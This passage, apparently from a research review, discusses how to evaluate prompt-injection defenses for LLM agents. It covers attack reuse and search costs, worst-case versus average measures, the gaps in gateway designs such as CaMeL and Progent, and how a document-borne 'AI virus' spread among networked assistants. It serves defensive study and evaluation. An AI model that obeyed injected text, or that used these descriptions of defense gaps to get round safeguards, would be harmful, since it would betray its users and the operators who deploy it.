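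Attackers can also reuse successful attacks. If a $200 search produces an attack that works on 1,000 copies of the same system, the search costs 20 cents per target. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) accounts for reuse by estimating the dollar cost of finding a jailbreak that works on many requests. Reuse is a realistic concern for prompt injection too, because one family of nearly identical attacks in the public competition worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models.

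Evaluators should measure the final success rate on fresh runs that weren't used to select the attack. Suppose 100 candidate attacks each have a true success rate of 10%, and evaluators test each one in ten runs. There is a 72% chance that at least one will succeed four or more times and appear to have a success rate of at least 40%. Searches also vary by luck, so evaluators need several independent searches per arm to separate the effect of the defense from that of a lucky search.

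Searching for attacks on a network takes a lot of compute because every attempt requires a complete run. A budget of 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios could require 32,000 runs per arm. Evaluators can reduce the number of runs by developing attacks on a few networks and testing the best ones on others. *Share-Borne AI Virus* did this, using 12 groups for development and 36 for testing.

### Averages and the worst case

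Many security engineers consider averages the wrong measure. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense should withstand the strongest possible attacker, who knows how the defense works and has plenty of computing power. On this view, experiments can show that a defense is broken but can never prove it robust.

This is a reason to prefer designs that rule an action out. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares prompt injection to attacks that smuggle commands into database queries. Programmers solved that problem by separating commands from data, after attempts to recognise malicious queries had failed. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some support. It tested whether models would leak secrets, and every defense that relied on the model eventually failed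 against an adaptive attacker. A check on outgoing text, written in ordinary program code, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

Such guarantees cover only what their rules describe. Narisetty and colleagues list several gaps:

- A rule about actions doesn't stop an injected document from producing a misleading summary.
- Information can leak through indirect signals, such as whether a program reports an error.
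- The system must correctly label which text to trust. In a network, a message from a trusted coordinator may contain an attacker's words.
- Some tasks require an agent to act on untrusted text, such as adding a meeting from an email to a calendar.

A guarantee can also make agents less useful. Narisetty and colleagues report that agents completed 77% of a benchmark's tasks with the design behind CaMeL and 84% without it. With the design in place, they found no successful injections of the kind it was built to stop.

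The case for measurement is that most deployed defenses, including hardened models and detectors, are probabilistic, and companies still have to choose between them. Nasr and colleagues themselves accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attacks. Systems with strict gateways need testing too, because a model may write the gateway's rules. Narisetty and colleagues tested this form of Progent with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Under the standard attack, Progent reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, but also reduced task completion from 45.2% to 27.1%. An attack adapted to the rule-writing model succeeded 2.6% of the time, though the researchers caution that this attack may have been weak. A stronger attacker could use only tools that the task requires, which is the gap Zhang and colleagues found in Progent.

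Choosing a defense by its average loss or by its worst case leads to different choices only in some circumstances. Suppose a company receives 1,000 standard attacks a year and loses $100 each time one succeeds. At the invented rates used earlier, it would lose $2,000 a year with the detector and $15,000 with the task check. If a successful targeted attack costs $100,000, the expected loss per targeted attack is $81,000 with the detector and $36,000 with the task check. The task check is therefore the better choice if the company expects more than about one targeted attack every three and a half years. If an action could ruin the company, the average loss is a poor guide, and a rule that blocks the action is worth some lost usefulness.

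### Which results carry over to other networks

The groups in *Share-Borne AI Virus* give some idea of what changes when a company applies published results to a network with a different layout, coverage or set of tasks. Across six domains, from healthcare to social gatherings, assistants that encountered an infected document adopted the attacker's goal 80% to 88% of the time. Infected documents made up 26% to 36% of readings, a wider range in relative terms. In the busiest groups, adoption fell to about 55% for Luna and Kimi-K2.6.

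Final infection rates carried over less well. For the same two models, the share of infected assistants could range from none to all across groups with similar workloads. In larger groups that ran longer and started with three infected documents, the attack reached 60% to 80% of Luna assistants, compared with 38% in the main experiment. Across the four models, group size, density and other measures of network structure had almost no correlation with spread. However, all the groups had randomly generated networks of similar density, so this result may not apply to chains or teams with a central orchestrator. Layout made a large difference in the coding team that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested.

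The ratio between two models' attack success rates may carry over between tasks better than the rates themselves. In the public competition, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 8.9% of attempts when it called tools and 16.2% when it operated a computer. The rates for Opus 4.5 were 0.6% and 1.1%. Both models' rates nearly doubled from tool calling to computer use, but Opus 4.5's was 93% lower in each setting. This is only one pair of models, and a ratio can't predict the risk in a setting where the measured rate was zero, as with Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment.

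The table lists results roughly from the most to the least likely to carry over.

| Result | What has to stay similar |
|---|---|
| Actions that a gateway rules out | The gateway's rules and the available tools |
| Susceptibility effect | The model, defense, task and kind of attack |
| Infectiousness effect | The same, plus what agents write and who reads it |
| Direct effect | The same, plus how often each group meets the attack |
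| Indirect, total and overall effects | All of the above, plus layout, coverage and the choice of hardened agents |

Evaluators can predict results in a new network by simulating its layout and planned coverage with the measured transmission probabilities, then check the prediction against a few real runs. They also need to search for adapted attacks again, because the new network may have routes that the old one lacked.
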